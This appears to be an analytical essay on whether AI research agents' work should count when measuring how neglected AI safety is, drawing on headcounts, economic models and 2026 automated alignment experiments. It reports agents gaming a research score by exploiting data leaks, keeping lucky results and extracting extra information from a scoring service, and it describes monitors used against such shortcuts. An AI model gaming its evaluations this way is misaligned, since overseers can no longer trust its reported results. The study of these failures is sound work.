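# Counting AI-performed research labor in measures of AI safety effort

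## How neglectedness is measured, and where AI labor enters

AI safety is the research and policy work that aims to keep AI systems, especially very capable ones, from causing serious harm. Alignment research is the part of it that tries to make such systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Donors and people choosing a career have favored the field partly because few people work in it. They measure a problem's neglectedness, meaning how few resources already go to it, by counting staff or money. Since 2025, AI systems have done a growing part of alignment research themselves, and a count of staff leaves their work out. How much that omission matters depends on what the count is for.

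### The formula

Neglectedness is one of three factors in a framework for comparing the world's problems, often called importance, tractability and neglectedness. The funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, created it. 80,000 Hours, an organization that advises people on careers that do good, later gave it a quantitative form. In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* the factors go by the names scale, solvability and neglectedness, and each is a ratio. Write G for the good done, S for the percentage of the problem that gets solved, P for the percentage by which resources grow, and N for the number of people or dollars added. Then:

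- scale = G/S
- solvability = S/P
- neglectedness = P/N

When the three ratios are multiplied, S and P cancel, so (G/S) × (S/P) × (P/N) = G/N. This is the good done per extra person or dollar, which is what a donor or job-seeker wants to know. In a made-up example, solving each percent of a problem is worth 10 points of good, a 1% increase in resources solves 0.02% of the problem, and one more person increases resources by 0.1%. The extra person is then worth 10 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.02 points.

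Solvability was once a qualitative score. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* describes the switch to the present definition, which is the share of the problem that doubling resources would solve. Doubling resources might remove 10 to 100% of the damage from an easy problem and perhaps 1% from a slow one.

The third ratio is the percentage increase from adding one more person, so calculating it requires the number of people already in the field. If that total is R, one more person is an increase of 100/R percent, which is 0.1% in a field of 1,000 people and 0.01% in a field of 10,000.

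*Against neglectedness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the formula divides by zero when nobody has worked on a problem (R = 0). It also objects that the percentage depends on other people's past contributions as much as on one's own. For example, giving $100 where others have given $100,000 is a 0.1% increase, while giving $200 where others have given $1 million is only a 0.02% increase. Finally, the essay argues that the values of the middle terms don't affect the answer because those terms cancel. The algebra is right, but 80,000 Hours splits the ratio because good done per person is hard to estimate directly, and the pieces are somewhat easier.

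### Logarithmic returns and the 1/R rule

Why should a large R count against a problem at all? 80,000 Hours gives the usual reason, which is that people take the best opportunities first, so later arrivals find less to do. It adds that returns "most likely diminish logarithmically". Write B for the benefit achieved so far and k and c for constants that depend on the problem. Logarithmic returns then mean

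B = k ln(R) + c.

One more unit of resource adds k ln(R + 1) − k ln(R), which is very close to k/R when R is large, so doubling R roughly halves the value of the next unit. Each doubling of a field produces the same amount of progress but requires adding twice as many people as the previous doubling.

Owen Cotton-Barratt makes the fullest case for the assumption that returns to research are logarithmic, in a series of posts for the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford. He proposes a "law of logarithmic returns" for areas that contain many disparate problems, meaning a good first approximation, like Moore's law. A companion post restricts it to areas whose problems are one-off and not too similar to each other. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries had arrived at a steady rate while the resources going into science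 grew exponentially, as logarithmic returns would predict. New drug approvals in the United States show a similar pattern, though Cotton-Barratt grants that other causes may be at work there.

The rule is weakest at the very beginning and end of a field, and AI safety is young. Cotton-Barratt cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler that used the number of first-rate contributors as a rather uncertain proxy for progress, and found logarithmic behavior in mature fields but a square-root relation in new ones. If benefits grow with the square root of R, the value of the next unit is proportional to 1/√R, so doubling the field cuts that value by about 29%, compared with 50% under logarithmic returns.

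*Against neglectedness* also considers problems that produce a benefit only once every piece is in place, and gives "getting friendly AI research right" as a possible example. If a solution takes a fixed amount of work, someone has to do all of it, and an hour contributed late is worth as much as an hour contributed early. R is then no guide to the value of the next researcher, except perhaps by indicating how much work is left. Much of present-day AI safety looks more like the many-problems case, with separate lines of work on interpreting models, testing them and securing them. But the all-or-nothing case would be hard to rule out, and anyone who thinks it applies should give less weight to conclusions drawn from 1/R.

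### What happens when R leaves something out

Every count of R omits some effort. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort, meaning work by groups deliberately trying to solve the problem. It leaves out indirect effort, such as general biomedical research that also helps against ageing. It argues that this omission is harmless because solvability accounts for it. If most of the useful work is indirect, doubling direct effort solves less of the problem, so solvability is lower.

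Leaving some effort out of the count does not bias the estimate if solvability and neglectedness are both measured against the counted effort. Suppose H is the counted effort and U is the uncounted effort, in the same units, and the two add, so that B = k ln(H + U) + c. Raising H by 1% then yields only H/(H + U) of what raising the total by 1% would yield. Multiplying that lower solvability by 1/H gives k/(H + U), which is correct. But someone who judges solvability by how fast the whole effort makes progress, and then divides by H alone, gets k/H, which is too high by a factor of (H + U)/H. If U equals H, the next person looks twice as valuable as they are. People mostly assign solvability scores by judgment, so this mistake is easy to make, and AI labor is a natural candidate for U.

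Whether U is large enough to matter depends on the decision being made. In the 80,000 Hours scoring table, a problem with one full-time worker or fewer scores 12 for neglectedness, and each tenfold increase subtracts two points, so 100 workers give 8 and 1,000 give 6. Doubling R lowers the score by only 0.6 points. The organization is reasonably confident in ranking two problems when their total scores differ by four or more, and treats a gap of three or less as a close call. Missing labor would have to multiply R by a hundred to move a problem four points by itself. A factor of two in R therefore makes little difference when comparing AI safety with malaria, but it halves the expected return for a funder deciding whether another safety researcher is worth a given salary.

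### Counts of people working on AI safety

Stephen McAleese has published two of the more detailed headcounts of the field, both in full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is one person's full-time work. The first, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), estimated about 400 FTE, with 300 in technical research and 100 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. 80,000 Hours gave the same total in January 2023 in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. It estimated that perhaps 800 more people worked in complementary roles.

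McAleese's September 2025 update, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated the field at about 1,100 FTE, with 604 technical FTE at 67 active organizations and 500 non-technical FTE at 49 organizations. The tables beneath the post add up to 645 and 489 instead, so the last two digits of these totals are unreliable.

Part of the rise from 400 to 1,100 is better counting, since the update covers more organizations than the first post did. If the whole rise were real, one more person in 2025 would be worth 36% as much as in 2022 under logarithmic returns, and 60% as much under square-root returns.

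McAleese listed organizations, checked each one's team page, LinkedIn and publications, and then made what he describes as an intuitive guess at its safety FTE. For earlier years he assumed that every organization had had its present staff since its founding, so he counted 30 safety FTE at Google DeepMind as far back as 2010. A reader who remembered the field in 2015 thought the resulting figure of about 50 for that year was too high, and McAleese agreed. The same assumption probably makes his fitted growth rate for technical staff, 21% a year, too low, because it ignores growth inside existing organizations.

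Most complaints in the comments were about people McAleese had missed. Several readers thought his counts of 40 technical FTE at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI seemed low, and one put DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. McAleese replied that he had included only teams working full-time on safety, and conceded that staff who spend some of their time on it could add a good deal. Others objected that he had in effect counted people at organizations that call themselves AI safety organizations, which leaves out many academics and several Chinese institutes. He also overcounted somewhat by including a few broad policy and ethics institutes whose staff mostly study other things. Another commenter noticed that McAleese's revisions to past years always went upward and inferred that the current technical figure was 50 to 100% too low, which would put the actual number at 900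 to 1,200 FTE. McAleese attributed part of the upward revision to his change of method, which weakens the inference, but the current figure still seems too low.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable count of the whole field for 2026. Olson (2026), *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (also published in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to*), reports a partial count by Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and estimated that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had 373 full-time safety staff, including 119 at Anthropic, among more than 11,000 employees. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the figures too low and declined to supply their own.

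McAleese's lists include only 105 people at those companies, technical and non-technical combined, and have no entry for xAI. Much of the gap comes from differing definitions. Glass.ai's was broad enough to include participants in bug bounty programs, temporary fellows and staff who protect users' mental health. Replacing McAleese's 105 with Glass.ai's 373 would raise the total to nearly 1,400, but that figure would mix two definitions of the problem, and 80,000 Hours warns that scale and neglectedness must use the same definition.

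The widest disagreement predates all of these counts. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, an essay from 2020, argued that headcounts ignore a great deal of ordinary academic work on subjects such as robustness and transparency. It started from a rough estimate of 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI, estimated what share of their work bears on long-term safety, and then discounted that work by 80% because the researchers were not aiming at the problem. If the share were 2%, for example, 84,000 academics would count as 1,680 before the discount and 336 FTE after it, nearly as many as McAleese's whole count for 2022.

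One critic in the comments thought the discount was far too small, because alignment probably needs focused attention and people working toward other goals will rarely help with its core problems. Another said this reasoning would make almost any field look less neglected, and that animal welfare is still neglected even though universities are full of people who study animals. These objections have force, and the essay makes only modest claims for its particular numbers. But the exchange shows that even before AI systems did research, R depended on a rate for converting hours of loosely related human work into hours of dedicated work, and reasonable people disagreed widely about what that rate should be.

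I will use 1,100 as the working value of R, though the true number of people could well be 50% higher.

### Research agents and the two kinds of compute

A research agent is an AI system that plans and carries out research over many steps with limited human direction. It is typically a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, connected to software that lets it run code and read the results. A person gives it a problem, such as finding a training method that makes a small model less likely to deceive its users. The agent proposes an approach, writes the code, starts a training run, checks the results and decides what to try next. It may repeat this process for hours.

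That differs from a researcher asking a chatbot to fix a script. The researcher is already counted in R as one FTE, perhaps a more productive one than before, while the agent is not counted in R.

An agent of this sort uses agent compute to plan, write code and interpret results, and experiment compute to train or test the models it is studying. Suppose an agent spends ten minutes writing a script that then trains a small model for six hours on rented chips. The six hours are experiment compute. A human researcher would have needed them too, and a university's headcount doesn't include its computing cluster. The ten minutes are agent compute, which replaces time a person would have spent writing the script.

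A budget figure for "safety compute" may cover both running agents and running experiments, which makes it a poor guide to how much labor the agents supply. The 80,000 Hours table does not separate them either. It has one column for annual spending and one for staff. When the two give different neglectedness scores, it uses the lower one, on the view that most of the resources are in that column. A problem with 1,000 staff and $1 billion a year would score 6 on staff and 4 on spending, so it would get a 4. Spending on agents would count in the spending column, together with chips for experiments, rent and salaries.

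The choice is starker in a headcount. If a laboratory runs a thousand agents on alignment problems, R stays at 1,100 when the agents are treated as equipment and rises to 2,100 when each is counted as one more researcher. Under logarithmic returns, the higher total cuts the value of the next human researcher to 52% of what it was, provided that agents and people do interchangeable work. Published experiments with such agents give some evidence of what they can do, but none of the headcounts has a rule for including them.

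## Is compute spent on research agents labor?

Any rule for including agents in R depends on a definition of labor. Economists who model automation look at whether a machine does a task that a worker would otherwise do. People who track the automation of AI research look at who leads the work. Statisticians and journal editors look for a person who is employed or can be held responsible. These tests classify research agents differently, but experiment compute is equipment under all three, so the dispute is over agent compute.

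### The substitution test

Under the substitution test, agent compute is labor to the extent that it does tasks a researcher would otherwise do. The idea comes from economic models that treat production as a list of tasks. Joseph Zeira's *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998) is an early one. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones restate it in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) roughly as follows. Output Y depends on n tasks:

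Y = A × X₁^a₁ × X₂^a₂ × … × Xₙ^aₙ

Here A is productivity, each X is the amount of one task that gets done, and the exponents are the tasks' weights, which add up to 1. A unit of a task takes one unit of labor if nobody has automated it and one unit of capital if somebody has. When workers and machines go where they are most useful, the formula reduces, apart from a constant, to

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

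where K is the stock of machines, L is the number of workers, and α is the combined weight of the automated tasks. If a project has four equally weighted tasks and machines do one of them, α is 0.25. Automating a second raises it to 0.5.

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo add to this picture in *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018) that as machines push workers out of old tasks, new tasks appear that people do better. Something similar may be happening in AI research. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), Chan, Padarath and colleagues divide that research into coming up with ideas, designing experiments, running them and analyzing the results. They expect that people may shift toward verifying that AI systems designed and ran the experiments correctly. A headcount could therefore stay at 1,100 while agents take over much of what those people used to do.

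Aghion, Jones and Jones also apply the task model to research itself, so machines can take over part of producing ideas. The research institute Epoch AI later built *GATE* (2025), a model that links automation to the supply of compute and to economic growth. In all of these models, machines count as capital, even when they do exactly what a worker did before. An economist can therefore agree that an agent is capital and still think that counting only L misses part of the research.

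The words "would otherwise do" make the test ambiguous. They could mean the hours a researcher would actually have spent, or the hours the job would have taken if someone had done it by hand. For some kinds of AI work, those two numbers are very different.

### The direction test

Under the direction test, an AI system's work is labor only if the system leads it. Applying the test requires a scale of who leads, such as the one in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). (O\*NET is a database of the tasks that make up about 1,000 American jobs.) The post lists more than sixty tasks in the research workflow of a leading AI company, such as watching a training run and catching problems, and rates each from 0 to 5. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rates its own research on the same scale. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the levels as AL0 to AL5, where AL stands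 for "automation level".

| Level | Epoch AI's name for it | What the AI system does |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | Adds nothing |
| AL1 | Marginal | Helps now and then with lookups, brainstorming or polishing text, without changing how people work |
| AL2 | Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person drives and reviews everything |
| AL3 | Collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
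| AL4 | Leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects course and approves the output |
| AL5 | Autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

The natural cut-off for counting this compute as labor is AL4. Up to AL3, a person still makes the decisions, and a headcount already includes that person. From AL4 upward, the person spends their time supervising, and the headcount leaves out most of the work.

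The share of work that passes depends heavily on that cut-off. Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August 2026 and more than 90% at AL3 or above, so lowering the cut-off by one level would more than triple the share. Epoch AI also describes its ratings as quite subjective. The level depends on how finely one divides the work, too, because an agent may fully control a small task within a project that a person directs closely.

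### The personhood test

Official statistics count people and equipment separately. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), the international standard for measuring research and development, covers expenditure and personnel in different chapters, and the title of the personnel chapter limits it to "persons employed and external contributors". Under those rules, an agent counts as a cost rather than as personnel. If a laboratory pays a monthly bill for access to a model, the bill counts as spending on services used within the year. If the laboratory buys chips and runs the agents itself, the chips count as a capital purchase.

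The OECD manual divides current spending into labor costs and other current costs. It puts payments for external research personnel under other current costs, but still includes those people in its chapter on personnel. A contractor who spends a year in another organization's laboratory therefore adds to that laboratory's headcount but not to its labor costs. So even under official rules, the heading a payment falls under doesn't settle whether the work it buys is labor.

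Authorship is a poor guide to labor, because journals' authorship rules establish who is responsible for a paper if it turns out to be wrong. For now, that has to be a person. In 2023 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, told researchers not to list chatbots as authors because a chatbot cannot take responsibility for the accuracy and integrity of the work. *Nature* and *Science* adopted similar rules that year. The committee also denies authorship to people who contributed only technical editing or general supervision, even though they worked too.

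### Five hard cases

The tests agree on very little below the level of a human researcher.

| Kind of work | Substitution | Direction | Personhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code completion | In small part | No (AL1 or AL2) | No |
| Literature search | Yes | Depends on who plans it (AL2 to AL4) | No |
| Classifier reading transcripts | Only for what a person would have read | Runs alone, but leads no research | No |
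| Agent running a 48-hour research loop | Yes | Yes (AL4 or AL5) | No |
| Agent checking other agents' code | Yes, if a person would have reviewed it | Yes, within a narrow task | No |

Code completion software suggests the next few lines while a researcher types. It saves the researcher a few seconds of typing at a time, and the researcher decides what to write and which suggestions to accept. It raises the output of somebody already in R.

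A literature search can fall on either side. A researcher who asks a chatbot for ten papers and then reads them is getting assistance at AL2. By contrast, in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, four "librarian" agents compiled a survey of earlier methods for the other agents to use before the main experiment began. That could have taken a research assistant a week, and it looks like AL4.

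The classifier is the hardest case. Anthropic runs automated monitors over its agents' activity, and according to Mint, one of them flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, after which about 50 go to people. If a person needs ten minutes to read a transcript, reading all 100,000 would take about 16,700 hours a week, or 417 FTE, which is 38% of McAleese's count for the whole field. But nobody would have hired 417 people to do this. If staff would otherwise have read 50 transcripts picked at random, the classifier replaced about eight hours of work, or 0.2 FTE. Under the substitution test, the answer can lie anywhere between those figures, and the lower one seems much closer to what "would otherwise do" ought to mean.

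A better reason to leave the classifier out is that running it isn't research and development under the OECD's definition, which requires an activity to be novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. Designing a better monitor can meet those conditions, but running a finished one over another day's transcripts doesn't, just as a hospital's routine blood tests are not medical research. Running the classifier is protective work, which belongs in a count of safety effort only if that count also includes the people who do protective work by hand.

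The 48-hour loop is the clearest case for counting compute as labor. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, five agents worked in parallel on one alignment failure at a time, such as deception. Each agent proposed a training method, wrote the code, had a small model trained with it, and used the score to choose its next attempt. This is the work researchers are paid to do. The loop suggests AL5 if we consider a single cycle, in which no person intervened, and AL4 if we consider the whole project, for which people chose the failures, set the benchmarks and wrote the rules. The work passes the direction test on both readings.

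Agents also checked other agents' code in that experiment. One monitor read the program for each proposed method and rejected any that broke the rules on training data, while another compared the program with the agent's written description of it. People would otherwise have to do this review, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint inside Anthropic. But there would be far less code to review if agents weren't writing it. Whether to count the checker depends on how one counts the agent it checks. If the conversion rate is based on finished results that passed review, it already includes the checker's work. If it is based on hours of running time, the checker's hours can be added, as a human reviewer's would be.

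The personhood test is easy to apply because it gives the same result in every row. But it groups 48 hours of unattended research with code completion, so it is little use for measuring how much research is being done.

### The argument for counting agents

The argument that agents belong in R is short:

1. Neglectedness is a measure of how much of the work will happen without you.
2. Agents now do some of that work.
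3. So the agents' work belongs in R.

The first premise follows from the usual reason for caring about R, which is that early work takes the best opportunities. If an agent has tested an idea for reducing deception, that idea is no longer open to the next researcher, just as if a human had tested it.

The words "without you" do exclude ordinary AI assistance that multiplies every researcher's output by the same factor u, if the next researcher would have the same tools. With H people and logarithmic returns, the benefit is B = k ln(uH) + c. One more person adds k ln(u(H + 1)) − k ln(uH), which is close to k/H. The u cancels because the assistance raises the newcomer's output in the same proportion as everyone else's, so the newcomer's value relative to the whole is unchanged. This is a good reason to leave code completion out of R, and it gives the direction test a justification it otherwise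 lacks.

Now add agents that will run whether or not the newcomer arrives. Let their work equal that of V researchers without AI assistance, so that B = k ln(uH + V) + c. The next person is then worth about

k / (H + V/u).

The agents belong in the total, but their output should first be divided by u, so that they are compared with researchers who have today's tools. Suppose there are 1,100 people, assistance doubles their output (u = 2), and agents do as much work as 550 unassisted researchers. R is then 1,100 + 550/2 = 1,375, and the next person is worth 80% of what they would be worth without the agents. Adding the full 550 would give 67%, which is too low.

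The number of some agents grows with the number of researchers. If every doctoral student in a university group runs three agents and couldn't supervise more, another student adds three more, and those agents cancel just as u did. Other agents are limited by a budget. If a company gives its safety teams a fixed compute allowance and the agents use all of it, one more employee doesn't change how many are running. Only agents of this second kind lower the value of the next researcher. Published figures on agent use don't separate the two kinds, and the difference could be large.

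The second premise is true, but for a narrower range of work than it may appear. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose failures that public benchmarks already measure. They contrast these with harder problems such as scalable oversight (supervising AI systems on work that people cannot easily judge). An agent that takes every opportunity to fix the measured failures still makes no progress on the harder problems. Agents seem to have limits even in capabilities research, where companies use them heavily. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data in 2026. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes an Anthropic co-founder as saying the review found that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

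Whether the conclusion holds therefore depends on the research problem. The agents are a direct alternative for a funder considering another person to tune small models against public benchmarks, but they may hardly matter to a funder considering a theorist. A single R for the whole field averages over both kinds of work, as it did when all the researchers were human.

### Objections

Agents' labor is worth counting separately even though budgets already include its cost. 80,000 Hours counts staff separately, and their salaries are in the budget too. It is hard to infer labor from a budget, even one that lists agent compute apart from experiment compute, because an hour of work costs far less from an agent than from a person. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at roughly $4 an hour and paid their human researchers $150. At those prices, $1 million buys 250,000 agent-hours or about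 6,700 researcher-hours. According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic warned that compute is an imperfect measure of attention to safety, because safety research can take a lot of time while needing less computing power than training a frontier model.

A more serious objection is that anyone with money can buy more agents tomorrow, whereas training a researcher takes years. A field short of researchers might therefore be neglected however many agents it runs. Chan and colleagues note that copies of an automated researcher could run in parallel as long as compute is available. But how fast a resource can grow is separate from how much of it is in use. Money can also move overnight, and the 80,000 Hours table has always included it. A field also can't add agents entirely at will, since someone has to find the compute, choose the problems and judge the results.

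Part of this objection still holds. A company can move ten thousand agents from safety to product work in an afternoon, which it can't do with ten thousand people. One week's count of agents is therefore a poor predictor of the next week's, so an estimate of R should use an average over several months and give the dates. The number of trained people is also worth knowing separately for someone deciding whether to train as a researcher, because those people will choose what the agents do.

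The last objection is that an agent has no aims of its own, so it isn't working on AI safety in the sense that a committed researcher is. The objection has some basis, since 80,000 Hours usually counts only deliberate effort. But the intention can come from an employer. An engineer who takes a laboratory job for the salary is part of the laboratory's direct effort, whatever they think about AI risk, because the laboratory has assigned them to the problem. An agent is assigned in the same way, and its assignment is often easier to verify because somebody wrote it down as an instruction.

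Lack of commitment may also matter because a researcher who wants models to be honest will be suspicious of a method that improves the score for the wrong reason, while an agent told to raise the score might not be. Chen and colleagues guarded against this with code monitors and a benchmark they hid from the agents. If such shortcuts get through, an hour of the agent's work is worth less than it appears and should be converted at a lower rate. Leaving the agent out altogether would set the rate at zero, which seems too low for work that passes those checks.

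### Entering the work once

Agent labor is easy to count more than once, because it leaves traces in several places. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours in a week and also has agents carry out a set of experiments. The agents run for 100 agent-hours and cost $400. Without them the experiments would have taken another 40 hours of a researcher's time. The week's work is worth 80 researcher-hours, or 2 FTE. Three honest records of it might look like this:

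- In a staff survey, the researcher reports getting twice as much done with AI. One person at double output is 2 FTE.
- The agent logs show 100 agent-hours. At a conversion rate of 0.4 researcher-hours each, that is 40 hours, or 1 FTE.
- The accounts show $400 for agents. At $150 an hour, that would have bought 2.7 hours of a researcher's time, or 0.07 FTE.

Adding them gives 3.07 FTE, which is 53% too high. Because the value of the next researcher is proportional to 1/R, the estimate of that value would be 35% too low.

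The staff survey is the most likely source of trouble, because people often express AI's contribution as uplift. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defines accelerating labor by a factor of Y as anything that would be as useful to an AI company as having its employees run Y times faster. This unit is reasonable, but it covers everything AI does, including work that agents lead. A count that uses it and also has a separate line for agents would count their work twice.

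Ordinary research statistics have a version of this problem. A foundation and a university can both report the same grant, one as the funder and the other as the performer, and the OECD's manual has a section on reconciling the two totals. Chan and colleagues avoid the problem for AI research by keeping separate metrics for researcher headcount, researchers' use of time, the distribution of compute and the capital share of spending, which they recommend reading together.

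For a single R, the rule that follows from the argument above is to enter each task once, under whoever or whatever led it:

- If a person led the task (AL0 to AL3), enter the person's hours and apply no multiplier for AI assistance.
- If an agent led it (AL4 or AL5), enter the agent-hours times a conversion rate, measured against a researcher who has today's tools. Time that people spent supervising stays with the people.
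- Keep money in its own column, and never convert it into FTE and add it to the other two.

In symbols, R = H + rA, where H is human work, A is agent work that would happen without the newcomer, and r is the conversion rate. The researcher's week comes to 1 + 1 = 2 FTE. If a survey of uplift is the only evidence available, it can replace the agent term, but the sum should never include both. The sum also makes the strong assumption that agents and people do interchangeable work.

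Counting agents that start other agents requires one more convention. If an agent divides a problem among five others and waits for them, counting all six for the full period would credit the waiting as work. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log every research job with pointers to the agent that started it and to whatever it started. With such a log, an auditor could group jobs that descend from the same agent, leave out the agents that were waiting, and separate the training runs, which are experiment compute, from the agents that launched them.

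### Agent work that also improves capabilities

R is supposed to measure safety work, but much of what agents do serves both safety and commercial purposes. The ten failures that Chen and colleagues studied included hallucination, where a model makes claims its source doesn't support, and prompt injection, where it follows instructions hidden in the material it is reading. Both are safety problems, but they also make a product worse, so a company with no interest in safety would pay to fix them. The experiment rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but a method that improved them would have passed this check.

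Published definitions differ on such work. Anthropic defines its own safety compute by subject, covering areas such as alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and evaluation, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). By this measure, safety's share of research compute was about 6% for one week in July 2026. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company considers this figure conservative.

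Dean and Larsen classify compute by its effect, and their test is much stricter. They count compute as capabilities compute if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also helps safety. Fixing hallucinations would probably count as capabilities work. They admit that a crisp definition is hard to give and that there are many edge cases. They are strict because they want outsiders to be able to verify that a company has slowed its capabilities research, and a company under pressure to slow down would be tempted to relabel that research as safety. As a check, they suggest publishing descriptions of perhaps 30 projects drawn at random from the non-capabilities category.

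Neither definition quite fits neglectedness. Classifying by subject includes work that would happen for commercial reasons, which is odd to call neglected. The strict rule excludes useful safety research because somebody might also profit from it. A funder needs to know how much safety progress will occur without their money. The hallucination work counts by that standard because it solves part of the problem, whatever the company's motive was. It resembles the academic robustness research that was disputed in earlier headcounts, and it needs a similar discount if much of the effort goes into something other than safety.

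The strict and broad definitions can serve as lower and upper bounds. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents on projects it classifies as safety, and 400 of them work on things with no plausible benefit to capabilities. The strict count is 400 and the broad count is 1,000. Counting some percentage of the other 600 would give a single number, but probably not a more accurate one, since nobody has a good way to set the percentage.

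The rule for what counts as safety work has to be the same for people and agents. McAleese counted staff by team, so a researcher on a safety team was one FTE even if half of that person's results ended up improving the product. Anyone who adds agents to his total under a stricter rule will underestimate the agents' share of safety work.

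## What AI agents have achieved in alignment research

How much agents add to R depends on what they can finish. Most of the evidence comes from two experiments that Anthropic published in 2026, in which agents scored much higher than human researchers. Software could score every attempt in both experiments. Another group gave agents research questions that had no automatic scoring. The agents handled the engineering well, but experts rejected the agents' papers.

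### Problems with and without a score

A research problem is outcome-gradable if software can score success on it. For example, a program can count how many of a fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) still work, so making a model resist them is outcome-gradable. Working out why safety training fails in situations nobody has tried is open-ended. The researcher has to choose a hypothesis, decide what evidence would settle it and notice when the approach isn't working, and no program can score those judgments.

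The boundary between open-ended and outcome-gradable problems can move. A good benchmark, meaning a standard set of test items with a scoring rule, makes part of an open-ended problem outcome-gradable. But a score can be a poor measure of what people care about, and then the problem isn't really outcome-gradable.

An agent with a reliable score can make up for weak judgment by trying many ideas and keeping whichever scores best. Without a score, either the agent or a person whose hours are already counted in R has to judge each idea.

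### The weak-to-strong experiment

Developers train models partly on human judgments of their answers, and those judgments will get harder to make if models come to know more than the people judging them. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested agents on a small version of this problem in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. A weak language model with half a billion parameters stands in for the human supervisor and labels training examples, getting some of them wrong. A stronger model with four billion parameters then learns from those labels. The research question is how to train the stronger model to outperform the weak one, which is possible because it already knows a good deal that the weak model doesn't.

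The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (s − w) / (c − w)

Here w is the weak teacher's accuracy, s is the student's accuracy after learning from the teacher, and c is the student's accuracy after training on correct labels instead. If w is 60%, s is 65% and c is 80%, the PGR is 0.25.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best one reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) score of 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days. Each had its own workspace, but they shared findings on a forum and could copy one another's code. They could also submit predictions for scoring without limit. After 800 agent-hours, their best method had a PGR of 0.97.

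However, the researchers were tuning four published methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones and could start from the researchers' code. The agents clearly far outperformed those four methods, but the experiment didn't test what two people could have achieved with another week and the same freedom.

The agents' work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. That covers the agents' inference (the computation a model does to produce its output) and the training runs they launched. Because it includes the training runs, the hourly figure is too high to use as the price of labor when converting the run into researcher-hours.

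The agents also gamed the score by exploiting accidental patterns in the data that gave answers away, keeping results that had come out well by luck, and getting more information out of the scoring service than the researchers had intended. None of the authors had predicted this. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the experiment, the researchers detected and disqualified these entries. But even honest attempts benefited from unlimited submissions. The best of many scores on one test set is partly luck, so the 0.97 is probably somewhat too high.

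As a better test, the researchers applied two of the methods to other data, in mathematics and coding, adjusting the settings but not the methods. The better one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still about double the coding score of the human-tuned methods. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse.

In a trial with Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's production training systems, one of the agents' methods gained 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes it as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one with a PGR of 0.78. The method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, partly from the stronger model's predictions, and corrects the labels before training. In production those predictions were too weak to correct much, and Wen and colleagues suspect they elicited them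 badly. The failure is therefore evidence only against this method as it was tried here. Neither account reports a production trial of the method that reached a PGR of 0.97.

PGR is also a limited measure because calculating it requires the correct labels, which people supervising a system that knows more than they do won't have. Anthropic acknowledges that it picked a problem "unusually well-suited to automation".

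### Ten alignment failures

In August, Chen and colleagues ran 48-hour research loops with the newer Claude Opus 4.8 on problems closer to everyday safety work. The agents worked on small open models with roughly two to seven billion parameters, and each method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. The agents tried to fix ten failures, including deception, hallucination, and sycophancy, where a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief.

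Software scored every method on three to five benchmarks for the failure in question. It calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean of those shares. An agent therefore had to make progress on every benchmark to score above zero. If a method closed 40% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, its ordinary average would be 27%, but its geometric mean would be zero.

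The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. For each of the ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Most of the gains also appeared in Petri, an automated audit in which one model tries to draw out bad behavior from another in conversation. These results are broader evidence of transfer than the April experiment produced.

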